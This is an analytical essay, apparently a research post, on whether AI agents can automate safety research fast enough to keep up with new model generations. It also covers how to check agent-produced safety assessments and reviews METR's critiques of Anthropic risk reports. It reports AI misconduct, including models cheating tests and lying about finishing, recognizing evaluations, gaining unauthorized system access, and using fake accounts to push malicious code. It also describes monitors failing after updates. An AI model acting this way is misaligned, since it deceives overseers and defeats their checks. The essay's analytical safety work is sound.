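|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6 months | 4 months | 2 months early |
| 3 times | 1.5 times | 2 months | 2.7 months | 3 weeks late |
| 3 times | 3 times | 2 months | 1.3 months | 3 weeks early |
| 10 times | 2 times | 0.6 months | 2 months | After three newer generations |

The study is late if the capabilities speedup is more than 1.5 times the safety speedup. This threshold is the original length of a generation divided by the original length of the study (6/4).

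Safety research could plausibly get only half the speedup. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes a scenario from Greenblatt with a year of "3× AIs" followed by a year of "10× AIs". He calls this scenario quite optimistic, but thinks half the benefit might still be lost to slow integration, safety precautions and the difficulty of accelerating safety work.

Adding more agents won't necessarily help. In the second row of the table, a single team studying one model at a time would need 16 months to study the six models that appear in a year, so its backlog would keep growing. A second team would clear the backlog, but each study would still finish three weeks late. Only shortening the study would fix that, and Amdahl's law limits how much it can be shortened if part of the work has to wait for people.

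Real generations are harder to count because some releases are only updates. Latent Space's *Claude Code's Next Era* (2026) lists new Claude models in June, July, August and September 2026, and Anthropic's *Announcements* dates the next ones to November 9, but several of these were updates such as Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The pace of improvement is a better guide. METR estimates that pace at 1.9 times what it was, so progress that used to take six months would take about 3.2 months. A four-month study would have to go about 27% faster to finish in that time.

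### How far published research is behind

Published evaluations of AI models already lag well behind the models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications, most of them journal articles, and found that the median model had been out for 474 days when the results appeared. The share of publications testing models at least a year old rose from 16% in 2023 to 69% in 2026.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured the lag in capability instead of days. Across 12,668 papers in fields such as medicine and law, the median paper's models were 10.45 points below the best public model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is more than the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag was growing by about four points a year. But it was only 3.5 points in the 746 papers that reported their test dates, so the larger figure may depend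 partly on estimated dates.

Neither study covers safety research specifically, and much of the delay comes from journal publication. An AI company's safety team can test a model before release and publish the results on release day. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) also notes that even a 500-day-old study may still be authoritative about what it tested, while a 20-day-old benchmark can already mislead if it is used to support a claim about "AI" in general.

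### Which safety work is most exposed

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* roughly estimates how many safety questions have to wait for the newest models. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to score 477 papers and posts from 2019 to 2025. Only 13 (2.7%) needed a leading model for their main result. Stronger models helped with another 32.9%, and the remaining 64.4% used weaker models or none.

Reliance on leading models varies a lot by area. None of the 43 works on theory needed a leading model or gained much from one, and neither did 86.5% of the interpretability work. Stronger models helped with 62.5% of the work on evaluations. Control and monitoring had the highest share of work that needed a leading model, at 8.9%, because safeguards are hard to test on a model too weak to get around them.

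These figures probably understate how much the newest models matter. The share that needed a leading model rises to 7.3% among the most cited quarter of works, and the dataset leaves out unpublished research inside AI companies. The dataset also covers only what researchers needed to get a result, not whether the result holds for later models. For example, a 2024 defense against unforeseen failures counts as not needing a leading model because its inventors showed it worked on Llama 2 and two older systems. Someone would have to test it again to find out whether it protects a current model.

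A safety team could sort its own work roughly like this:

| Safety work | When a new model arrives | Exposure to the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Studying behavior that first appears in stronger models | Researchers can only start now | Highest |
| Measuring a model's weaknesses or how often it misbehaves | They have to measure again | High |
| Detectors trained on a model's internal state | They have to check each detector and often recalibrate it | Medium |
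| Training methods | They may need new settings | Medium |
| Tools and pipelines that accept any model | They can run them the same day | Low |
| Theory | Proofs still hold, though the new model may violate their assumptions | Lowest |

### Do findings carry over?

Attacks developed on one model generation seem to work poorly on others. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an automated search to find attacks on four generations of Google's open Gemma models. On average, 12% to 34% of the attacks worked on the generation they were developed against, but only 1% to 8% worked on any other. Newer models weren't always safer, since Gemma 3 was easier to attack than Gemma 2, though Mitra treats this pattern as tentative because it rests on only three searches per model. The search itself worked on every generation and took about four hours, so a team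 with the tool can quickly replace an outdated list of attacks.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also found that newer releases were safer in some model families and less safe in others, so researchers can't correct old results by assuming a trend. Old results can also be too pessimistic. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models took over partway through a series of misaligned actions, and Claude 3 Haiku avoided continuing them about 58% of the time, compared with about 94% for the much newer GPT-5.2. Release date predicted a model's behavior better than size did.

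The most thorough test is in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). Earlier researchers had trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also became hostile and deceptive on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced this in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models. Only two of the open models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in one run, including another version of the 671-billion-parameter model, so size isn't the whole explanation. A team that used only small models as stand-ins would probably have missed the problem.

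The fix, stopping training early, carried over to other models better than the misalignment itself did. It prevented the misalignment in all five affected open models and kept 93% of the new skill on average, because the models learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned. But the last safe stopping point ranged from step 8 to step 36 of 40, so agents would have to find it again for each new model.

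Other training methods have had mixed results. The fixes that Chen and colleagues' agents found still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, while the weak-to-strong method that Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4 had no clear effect.

Detectors that look for a pattern in a model's internal state can fail after changes much smaller than a new generation. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that they mostly survived quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, but that further training often made them unreliable. The pattern was usually still there but no longer matched what the detector had learned to look for. Researchers could sometimes repair the detector without new labeled examples, but they had to retest it to find out that it had failed.

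*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary detectors for one small model lost 8 to 10 points after minor safety training, on an accuracy scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. A more portable design lost less than 5 points.

Moving a detector to a different model is riskier. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), researchers calibrated a warning system on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It worked well on Microsoft's Phi-4, but on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model one version missed every case of misalignment. Recalibrating it on that model reduced the misses to 16.4%. Agents can do this kind of recalibration if someone has kept the tests and labeled examples it requires.

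Evaluations can also lose their value, as Anthropic's existing alignment tests did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned to recognize them. The same may happen to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Lindsey cites a report from OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A pipeline built around such a monitor would run on the new model without errors but might catch fewer problems.

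### Ways to keep up

Developers could use each model to help align the next. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, people and the current agents work out how to align the next agent and estimate how likely it is to be scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the new agent joins the workforce and helps align its own successor. The plan assumes that the first agent isn't scheming and that each step up in capability is small enough for the current agents to handle. Claude Sonnet 5's repair of an early version of Opus 4.8 is encouraging, but those two models were almost equally capable. Shorter generations help only if each step up in capability is also smaller.

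The plan also depends on getting each safety assessment right the first time, since a mistake could put a misaligned model into use. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment will take several rounds of experiments even with AI's help, and that companies will keep deploying AI in higher-stakes settings in the meantime. In the worked example, three rounds of 2.7 months each would take about eight months, or four model generations.

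Researchers can start earlier by studying weaker models as stand-ins for stronger ones. This assumes that the weaker model already shows the behavior and responds to the same fixes. The assumption seems reasonable for blackmail in fictional dilemmas, since the open model DeepSeek-R1 blackmailed someone in 79% of trials of one scenario. It would have failed for emergent misalignment if researchers had used only small models. Testing several sizes would at least show whether a problem grows with scale. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that researchers can currently test alignment methods reliably only on models that are weaker than people and often give themselves away. Those methods may not work on more capable models.

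A third option is to build the tools before the models arrive. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* describes an ideal pipeline where developers could plug in any new model and immediately improve safety. It distinguishes automating processes that people have designed, much of which it says is possible now, from automating research itself, including coming up with ideas. The post predicts that later AI systems will make almost all of this preparation obsolete, but argues that a head start of a few months or years is worth the effort.

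Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks shows how this can be worthwhile. Going by the dates in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the search took nearly eight months to develop, longer than a generation in the worked example, but each run takes only a day or two. Such a pipeline relies on new models failing in ways its builders anticipated. It also has to keep working as models change, so a team should regularly plant new flaws and check that the pipeline still finds them.

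Finally, a company can delay each release until the safety work is done. Findings then don't have to carry over from older models, but the company has to accept the delay even if competitors don't wait. If its own agents are already using the new model to build the next one, the company would have to restrict that use too, or the study would still finish after the next model was ready. In the worked example, the delay would be about three weeks per generation if the study found nothing wrong. If it found a serious problem, the company would need time to fix it and then another 2.7 months to repeat the study.

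## Checking research that AI agents produce

Agents often finish safety research long before anyone knows whether the results can be trusted. In July 2026, Anthropic had agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts to find out quickly whether Claude had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff discovered those transcripts only in August, while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them.

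Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of the search, since one that misses 30% of incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time.

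People can recognize a break-in once they read the right transcript, but they can't conclude from any single transcript that a model is safe to release.

### The plan and its third way to fail

In their May 2026 paper, Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan for automating alignment research in three stages. A company first builds agents that can do empirical alignment work and confirms that they aren't scheming. It then uses them to build the safety case for each new generation of agents, automating more of the research each time. Once agents outperform people at every relevant task, they take over main responsibility for the research.

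For each new generation of agents, the overall safety assessment has to show a low chance of scheming, and this estimate has to be calibrated. If a company rates 100 agents as 99% likely to be safe, about 99 of them should be safe.

The plan could fail because a scheming agent sabotages the research. It could also fail because nobody finds a way to align the next agent, but then people would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues focus on a third possibility, in which honest agents and careful people produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong.

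Early in the plan, people make the judgments that an assessment depends on most. They choose the targets, decide whether results will hold outside the experiments, and put the assessment together. Later, agents propose the metrics and increasingly write the assessments, while people act more like a funding body that reviews the results of its grants. If an agent invents a flawed metric, every later study that optimizes for it has the same flaw.

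### Judgments that people get wrong

A safety assessment includes several fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise and that people systematically misjudge. These include deciding what a proxy, such as an honesty test, shows about the model's alignment, combining all the evidence, and choosing which research directions deserve more work.

The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic recently disagreed about a judgment of this kind. In one of the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to try to pressure a real developer into accepting malicious code. Both organizations found it the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Improved training would be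 a reason to trust the newer models. If they recognized the test, their good behavior is weak evidence of how they would behave outside it, and more runs of the same test wouldn't settle which explanation is right.

Other sciences have recovered from bad judgments by continuing to experiment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, in the luminiferous aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves. They gave it up after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this kind of correction, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake.

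That argument is too pessimistic about current models. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, but the company later found it and notified the people affected. Researchers can still learn from mistakes like this while the damage is limited. The argument is much stronger for a model that could do irreversible harm the first time someone wrongly trusts it.

### Why agents' errors may be harder to spot

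Human researchers make mistakes too, so the useful comparison is between the errors that remain after review in their work and in agents' work. Bowkis and colleagues expect more to remain in agents' work, mainly because of how developers train agents. If people reward research that looks right to them, training removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest.

Suppose an agent's work contains 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 95%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. Reviewers catch 57.5 errors on average and miss 42.5. Now suppose that training removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, leaving 2.5 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones. Reviewers of the new work catch about 10 errors, 82% fewer than before, and miss about 32, only 24% fewer. The agent has improved, but reviewers who judge it by the errors they catch would greatly overestimate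 how much.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, such as revealing the purpose of a test in a file name, and reviewers may not know to look for them. Some solutions for very capable AI may depend on concepts that people can't follow. Agents produce so much research that reviewers may rush their checks. Agents that share weights and training data may make the same mistake in many studies at once.

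These are mostly arguments about the future, though Bowkis and colleagues also cite results from current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. But they also say that many of today's errors are relatively easy to catch. The figures show that models behave badly on tasks they can't do, but not whether the errors get past reviewers.

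Scientists usually publish what worked and leave out their failed attempts, whereas AI agents record everything by default, as Wen and colleagues point out. A reviewer who suspects that an agent picked its best result from 50 attempts can look at the other 49, which is rarely possible with a human paper. But complete logs don't help the reviewer notice a bad assumption that the agent also makes.

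Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could replace some of this argument with data. One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with agents' help. The results would show which kinds of error each kind of review misses. Deliberately hidden errors may differ from natural ones, as planted flaws in model organisms may, but the experiment would at least measure the share of hidden errors that a team catches.

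### Ten papers with one assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. All ten assume the persona selection model, roughly the idea that training selects one of the many characters a model has learned to play. If that is the wrong way to understand the agent, all ten could be misleading.

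Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that before any research, there is a 20% chance that the agent is scheming. In each paper, a safe agent always gets a favorable result and a scheming agent gets a favorable result half the time, so each favorable paper is two-to-one evidence that the agent is safe.

In 10,000 cases like this, the agent is scheming in 2,000 and safe in 8,000. If the papers are independent, a scheming agent gets ten favorable results in only one of every 2¹⁰, or 1,024, cases. That leaves about 2 scheming agents and the 8,000 safe ones, so the chance of scheming is about 0.02%.

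Now suppose that all ten papers depend on one assumption with a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, every agent gets favorable results. The assumption is false in 200 of the 2,000 scheming cases, and all 200 agents pass. About 2 of the other 1,800 pass as well. The ten papers are as favorable as before, but 202 of the 8,202 agents that pass are scheming, so the risk is about 2.5%, a hundred times higher than it seemed.

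The same calculation works with odds, which are the chance of scheming divided by the chance of safety. The initial odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

independent papers: 0.25 / 1,024 ≈ 0.00024, a probability of 0.024%

shared assumption: 0.25 × (0.1 + 0.9 / 1,024) ≈ 0.025, a probability of 2.46%

| Favorable papers | Chance of scheming if independent | Chance of scheming with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
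| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 12.1% |
| 5 | 0.78% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.024% | 2.46% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.44% |

After ten papers, more of the same kind barely reduce the risk. Agents could write another thousand without bringing it below 2.4%. A single paper of the same strength that didn't need the assumption would halve the risk to about 1.2%. Testing the assumption could help even more, since reducing the chance that it is false from 10% to 1% would lower the risk to about 0.27%. A team with many agents should therefore have some of them look for assumptions that its studies share, and others look for evidence that doesn't depend on them.

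In practice, nobody has a complete list of the shared assumptions or knows how likely each is to be false. Some are obvious, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Others come from the agents' common training or from biases that all the human reviewers share. A group of papers can also be related in ways that comparing them in pairs doesn't reveal. These relations can change suddenly. For example, if a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every study that ruled this out becomes unreliable at once.

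Safety engineers sometimes map such relations with Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how the probability of one claim depends on others. This helps only with relations somebody has thought of. Another option is to base the assessment on a few key papers, but then people have to trust whoever chose the papers, and that may be an AI agent.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having one agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would read only these studies and predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the accuracy of its predictions would be the new studies' score. People would have much less to check. But if all the original papers share a false assumption, the new studies could get a perfect score by reproducing it.

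### Two remedies that are incomplete

If people can't reliably judge these tasks, developers can't simply train agents on human approval. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two alternatives.

Developers could train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones. For example, to get an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest, they could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which is easy to score. An agent that does this well may have learned a lot about what makes models honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent has only learned to predict their results.

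Someone has to judge the agent's experiments to find out whether the skill carried over, but people already couldn't judge that kind of work. A good enough theory of how training generalizes would avoid the problem, but nobody has one yet.

The second remedy is scalable oversight. Even if people split a question into parts and judged each one correctly, they would still have to combine the answers. Debate relies on the assumption that this is simple, because it breaks a claim into steps from which the conclusion logically follows. In a safety assessment, however, the answers are probabilities that depend on one another. A judge who evaluated each of the ten papers perfectly would report ten times that the evidence favors safety two to one, and those verdicts would not reveal the assumption that the papers share.

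Researchers could test how good agents are at this step by having them forecast groups of related events whose outcomes the testers already know. An agent that treats related events as independent would be overconfident about how many will happen. Good results would be encouraging, though the relations between research papers may be much harder to see than those between, say, elections in neighboring states.

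### When checking is easier than inventing

Producing good research is often harder than recognizing it. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' weak-to-strong methods than they would have needed to invent them. The agents' code grew more complex as scores first rose, but later its complexity stayed almost unchanged while scores kept rising. The agents usually tested which parts of a method were useful and removed most of the others.

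This is good evidence that people can still follow agents' work on a problem of this kind. But the problem had a score, so people only had to understand why a method worked and check that the agent hadn't cheated, not decide what the result meant for the safety of a real model. Even a method that people understood well had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4.

Wen and colleagues expect that if developers reward only results, agents will produce ideas that are hard to verify. They suggest also training agents to make their work legible, which should help when methods are needlessly obscure. But if people reward whatever seems clear to them, an agent might learn to write a simple, persuasive explanation that leaves out the difficult part.

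### Judging how the work was done

When people can't judge a piece of research directly, they can examine the process that produced it. Similarly, a patient who can't tell whether a surgeon is operating correctly can still ask about the surgeon's training and how earlier patients did. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation, as opposed to output-focused evaluation, which examines the research itself. In practice, most evaluations combine the two.

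People can study how an AI agent behaves on tasks whose answers they know, or look inside it for signs of what it is doing. Carlsmith thinks studying behavior alone could be extremely powerful if scheming isn't a concern. He is less sure how far people can get by evaluating an agent's output, even with AI help. For instance, he doubts that AI help would enable average crowd workers to evaluate new research in string theory.

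A team might give an agent 200 alignment studies completed after its training data ends, and find that it judges 95% of them correctly. That would be a good reason to take its opinion of a new study seriously. The team would still have to make a fuzzy judgment about whether the new study resembles the 200, because the test can only include questions that someone has managed to answer, which may be the easier ones.

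Process-focused evaluation also doesn't solve the problem of correlated evidence. If one agent produced all the studies, a mistake about its reliability affects the evaluation of every study. The two kinds of evaluation work best when they can contradict each other. For example, people could check a random sample of the agent's conclusions in depth, and trust the rest only if the agent's track record predicts how well the sample holds up.

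### METR reviews a real assessment

Anthropic's second general risk assessment, published in August 2026 and covering February to July, raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). People and AI both helped evaluate this risk, and the assessment includes a review by Claude.

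The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, unknown misalignment that affects their behavior everywhere. Four supporting claims lead to it:

| Evidence | How likely Anthropic considers such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training processes designed to cause problems | Somewhat unlikely |
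| The processes that trained these particular models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

Two results of "unlikely" and two of "somewhat unlikely" can together support "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent, and they may not be. If models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, both the new alignment assessment and the conclusion that earlier models were fine could be weaker. Anthropic lists that possibility among the assessment's limitations. Claude's review may catch gaps and errors, but Claude is a poor source of independent evidence about whether Claude models are misaligned.

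METR published its review of this section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also believed that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

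Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the assessment. Anthropic could have redacted the review or prevented its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Reviewers who see only a company's own account can find weak arguments in it, but they are much less likely to find evidence that the company overlooked.

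METR had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's February 2026 assessment. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original document. Its own tests helped persuade it, because they indicated that the model couldn't automate research in key fields. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In March, METR (2026) reviewed a separate assessment of the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage work, and disagreed mainly about how well Anthropic's alignment tests could detect problems in a model that recognizes tests.

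So Anthropic could be right about the risk even though its argument was inadequate. Someone who judged the assessments only by whether disaster followed would have counted them as successes. That record would be little help in assessing a more capable model, because limited capabilities would no longer make up for weak evidence of alignment. The safety margin from limited capabilities may already be shrinking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks they may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

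## Whether the most important problems are the least automatable

Judging whether the evidence shows that a model is safe is one of the hardest safety tasks to give to agents, and possibly the most important. A reader of the May ranking of ten safety fields commented that, more generally, the parts of alignment research that are hardest to automate also seem to be the most important. The only exception the reader could think of was reverse-engineering whole models. If the reader is right, a team that gives agents the tasks they do best will mostly speed up the least important work.

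### The claim, and why it depends on the threat model

An agenda is automatable to the extent that agents can do its remaining work and someone can tell whether they did it well. It is important to the extent that further progress on it would make a catastrophe less likely. The claim is that more important agendas tend to be less automatable.

Which problems matter most depends on what one thinks could go wrong. Flaws in AI systems may show up in tests or early use, while the damage is limited and developers can still fix them. Africa describes a belief that alignment problems will stay easy to identify and solve, even if people find them late, and expects this belief to encourage companies to race. Alternatively, flaws may stay hidden. A model might behave well whenever anyone checks, perhaps because it is scheming, and cause serious harm only when nobody can stop it.

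The ratings below run from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They are the author's judgment, not measurements.

| Agenda | Automatable | Important if flaws are obvious | Important if flaws are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training for known failures | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Jailbreak red teaming and robustness | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Model organisms | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| AI control | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Behavioral evaluations | 3 | 5 | 3 |
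| Scalable oversight | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Studies with human participants | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Theory | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Overall safety assessments | 1 | 3 | 5 |

With these ratings, more important problems tend to be more automatable if flaws are obvious (a correlation of +0.38) and less automatable if flaws are hidden (−0.70). So the claim that the most important problems are the least automatable holds only under the hidden-flaw threat model. If someone is unsure and takes a weighted average of the last two columns, the correlation turns negative once hidden flaws get more than about 35% of the weight.

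Much of the −0.70 correlation comes from the top two rows, and without them it is only −0.29. Those two agendas, fixing known failures and blocking outsiders' attacks, are the easiest to automate, and neither helps much against a model with a hidden goal. Model organisms and AI control are both fairly automatable and useful against hidden flaws, so a team worried about scheming still has plenty of work for its agents.

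### The case for the claim

Developers can often grade capabilities by waiting for the results. A reader of Carlsmith's essay imagines giving an AI an account with $100,000 in it and promising a reward if the owner can later withdraw $1 billion. The owner grants the reward only after spending a year checking for crimes and other "funny business". This takes competent lawyers and accountants, but nobody has to judge the AI's business decisions. The reader concludes that companies could automate much of the economy this way without learning to evaluate AI work well. If so, alignment researchers can't count on companies to solve the evaluation problem for them.

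*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a similar series of training goals. A developer could train an AI to increase the value of a simulated trading account, then a real one, then a whole company. Each goal gives more direct feedback than the last but carries more financial and legal risk. An irresponsible company could probably get several rounds of feedback even on the riskiest goal. Profit can also provide feedback on fuzzy tasks, such as writing a good document about company culture. Alignment researchers have no such series of goals for preventing an AI takeover.

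Another reader of Carlsmith's essay suggests that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate, in which case no amount of work on automating alignment would close the gap. The reader thinks society would then need norms or laws to slow capabilities research. Carlsmith agrees that this is very possible, and wants restraint on capabilities even if people manage to automate alignment research.

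These arguments compare alignment with capabilities. The claim about safety agendas also requires showing that the work people must judge for themselves matters most. The best argument for this is that the other work depends on it. If an honesty test doesn't measure honesty, 10,000 agent-hours spent improving the score are worth very little. Bowkis and colleagues expect these judgments to get harder, since a more capable model has more ways to be misaligned. People would have to test for more properties, and some misaligned strategies would be harder to detect.

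Important work that agents can't do is a serious problem only if there is more of it than people can do in time. Ten good researchers might be able to choose the measures for thousands of agents, but not if each choice takes them a year and new models arrive every two months.

### Automating the empirical work first

Carlsmith's plan works only if people can do enough of the conceptual work themselves at the start. He assumes that building a safe superintelligence will take a lot of conceptual research that nobody can test at the time. But he is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP won't need major advances of this kind. It would mainly need far more of the empirical research that people already do, which agents can increasingly take over. The MVP could then help with the conceptual research. If the MVP itself needed major conceptual advances, the plan would be circular, because people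 would need an MVP's help to build the first one.

Empirical research could help with conceptual work by showing when skills carry over to tasks that people can't grade. Carlsmith gives the example of physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can grade only the first two. Researchers could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence it would also do well on level 3. Automated researchers could run thousands of such studies in different subjects.

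One reader objected that the model might learn to produce answers that look good to people. On levels 1 and 2, where people can grade reliably, such a model would do as well as one that had learned physics. It would give wrong answers only on level 3, where nobody would notice. This is a strong objection, and more studies on levels 1 and 2 wouldn't answer it. Sandwiching would catch such a model if experts could grade level 3, but it wouldn't work for research that no expert can grade.

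Even if their skills don't carry over, agents can help by freeing researchers' time. Wen and colleagues point out that time spent on well-specified problems is taken from vaguer, riskier work that needs human judgment more. Suppose a team spends 60% of its time on well-specified problems. If agents take over all of that work and reviewing it takes 20% of the team's time, the team has 80% left for everything else, twice as much as before. That is a useful gain, but even if the agents' work needed no review, the team would have at most 2.5 times as much time for everything else as before. For a larger gain, agents would have to do some of the vaguer work too. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would make that possible, though their methods haven't yet transferred reliably.

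### The case that checkable evidence is enough

Some optimists reject the claim because they think the least automatable work isn't so important. According to Africa, they argue that alignment may not need much strategic judgment, not that AI will soon have good strategic judgment. If several independent kinds of evidence can show that a model is safe, people mainly have to gather that evidence and weigh it. Africa considers this disagreement crucial. If the optimists are wrong, strategic judgment is very important and can't be replaced by easier work.

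The history of engineering gives the optimists some support. Carlsmith asks how much of the research behind rockets and nuclear reactors was impossible to check with experiments or mathematics. Engineers needed to understand rockets and reactors deeply, but they could test most of that understanding as they went along. Wen and colleagues also question how much research depends on taste, the ability to recognize a promising idea in advance. On their weak-to-strong problem, an elegant method might do worse than a simple one, so trying many different ideas may be enough. Most small judgment calls in an alignment project may also make no difference to its conclusion.

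However, engineers can let a rocket explode on a test stand and learn from it. Wen and colleagues' problem had a score that showed which ideas worked, so their result is weak evidence about whether taste matters without such a score. Bowkis and colleagues contrast physics, where experiments have been good at exposing mistakes, with psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify and correction works less well. They warn that most alignment research could be wrong at any given time without anyone being able to tell. The different kinds of evidence also have to be independent, because one shared assumption can undo most of their combined value, as the example of the ten papers showed.

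*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* suggests that the disagreement comes down to how much measurable progress on today's models helps with superhuman ones, and whether models improve gradually or in jumps. A commenter on the note finds it encouraging that progress has been fast but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases. If that continues, each model will resemble the one before it, and evidence about one will be more relevant to the next. Relying on many kinds of checkable evidence therefore seems reasonable for models slightly more capable than today's, but it is risky for much more capable ones, since some findings don't carry over even between current generations.

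### When effort follows what is easy to score or explain

People prefer to work on measurable problems even when AI agents aren't involved. *The Field of AI Alignment* compares most safety researchers to someone looking for lost keys under a streetlight, because they work on easy problems instead of ones that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives. The essay mostly assumes this rather than arguing for it.

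Agents probably strengthen this preference by making scored work so easy to do. Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that were widely studied and plausible in real products. They contrast these with harder-to-supervise problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal information it has learned. Their choice was sensible for an experiment, but a company that assigned all its agents this way could report steady progress every month while learning nothing about flaws that have no benchmark.

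Companies also need to understand a problem before they will devote agents to it. Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't release an AI until someone has solved it. They may release an AI despite an illegible problem because they don't see why it matters. One illegible problem Dai lists in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* is that AI needs to be good at philosophy to help with safety research.

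Dai argues that solving legible problems can be harmful because it brings a model's release forward. For example, suppose a company will release a model as soon as it has solved a legible problem, which will take three years. Researchers will solve an illegible problem in two years, before the release. If agents reduce the work on the legible problem to one year but can't help with the illegible one, the company will release the model a year before the illegible problem is solved. On this view, making a problem legible is almost as good as solving it. Dai advises researchers to consider moving to a problem that is still obscure once leaders understand the one they are working on.

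The argument assumes that leaders wait to release models until the problems they understand are solved. One reader doubts this, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving its chatbot Grok. If leaders release models regardless, solving legible problems doesn't speed up releases, and explaining illegible ones won't delay them. Leaders probably wait in some cases. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents compromised its systems, though that problem was obvious.

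Dai's advice faces two other good objections. Dai relates an argument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that people may have to solve a legible problem, such as aligning current models, before they can solve a less legible one. Being hard to explain is also not evidence that a problem is important, and the reader who cites the Pentagon contract worries that important problems may usually be legible. In that case, Dai's advice would send scarce researchers to obscure problems that don't matter.

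A commenter on *Problems I've tried to legibilize* thinks alignment work at AI companies will almost by definition be on legible problems. The commenter makes exceptions for people who can explain why their work is different, or who are trying to make illegible problems clearer to their colleagues. A company could make room for work on illegible problems by reserving, say, a fifth of its safety researchers' time and agent budget for problems they choose before asking whether anyone can score the results.

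### Making an important agenda easier to automate

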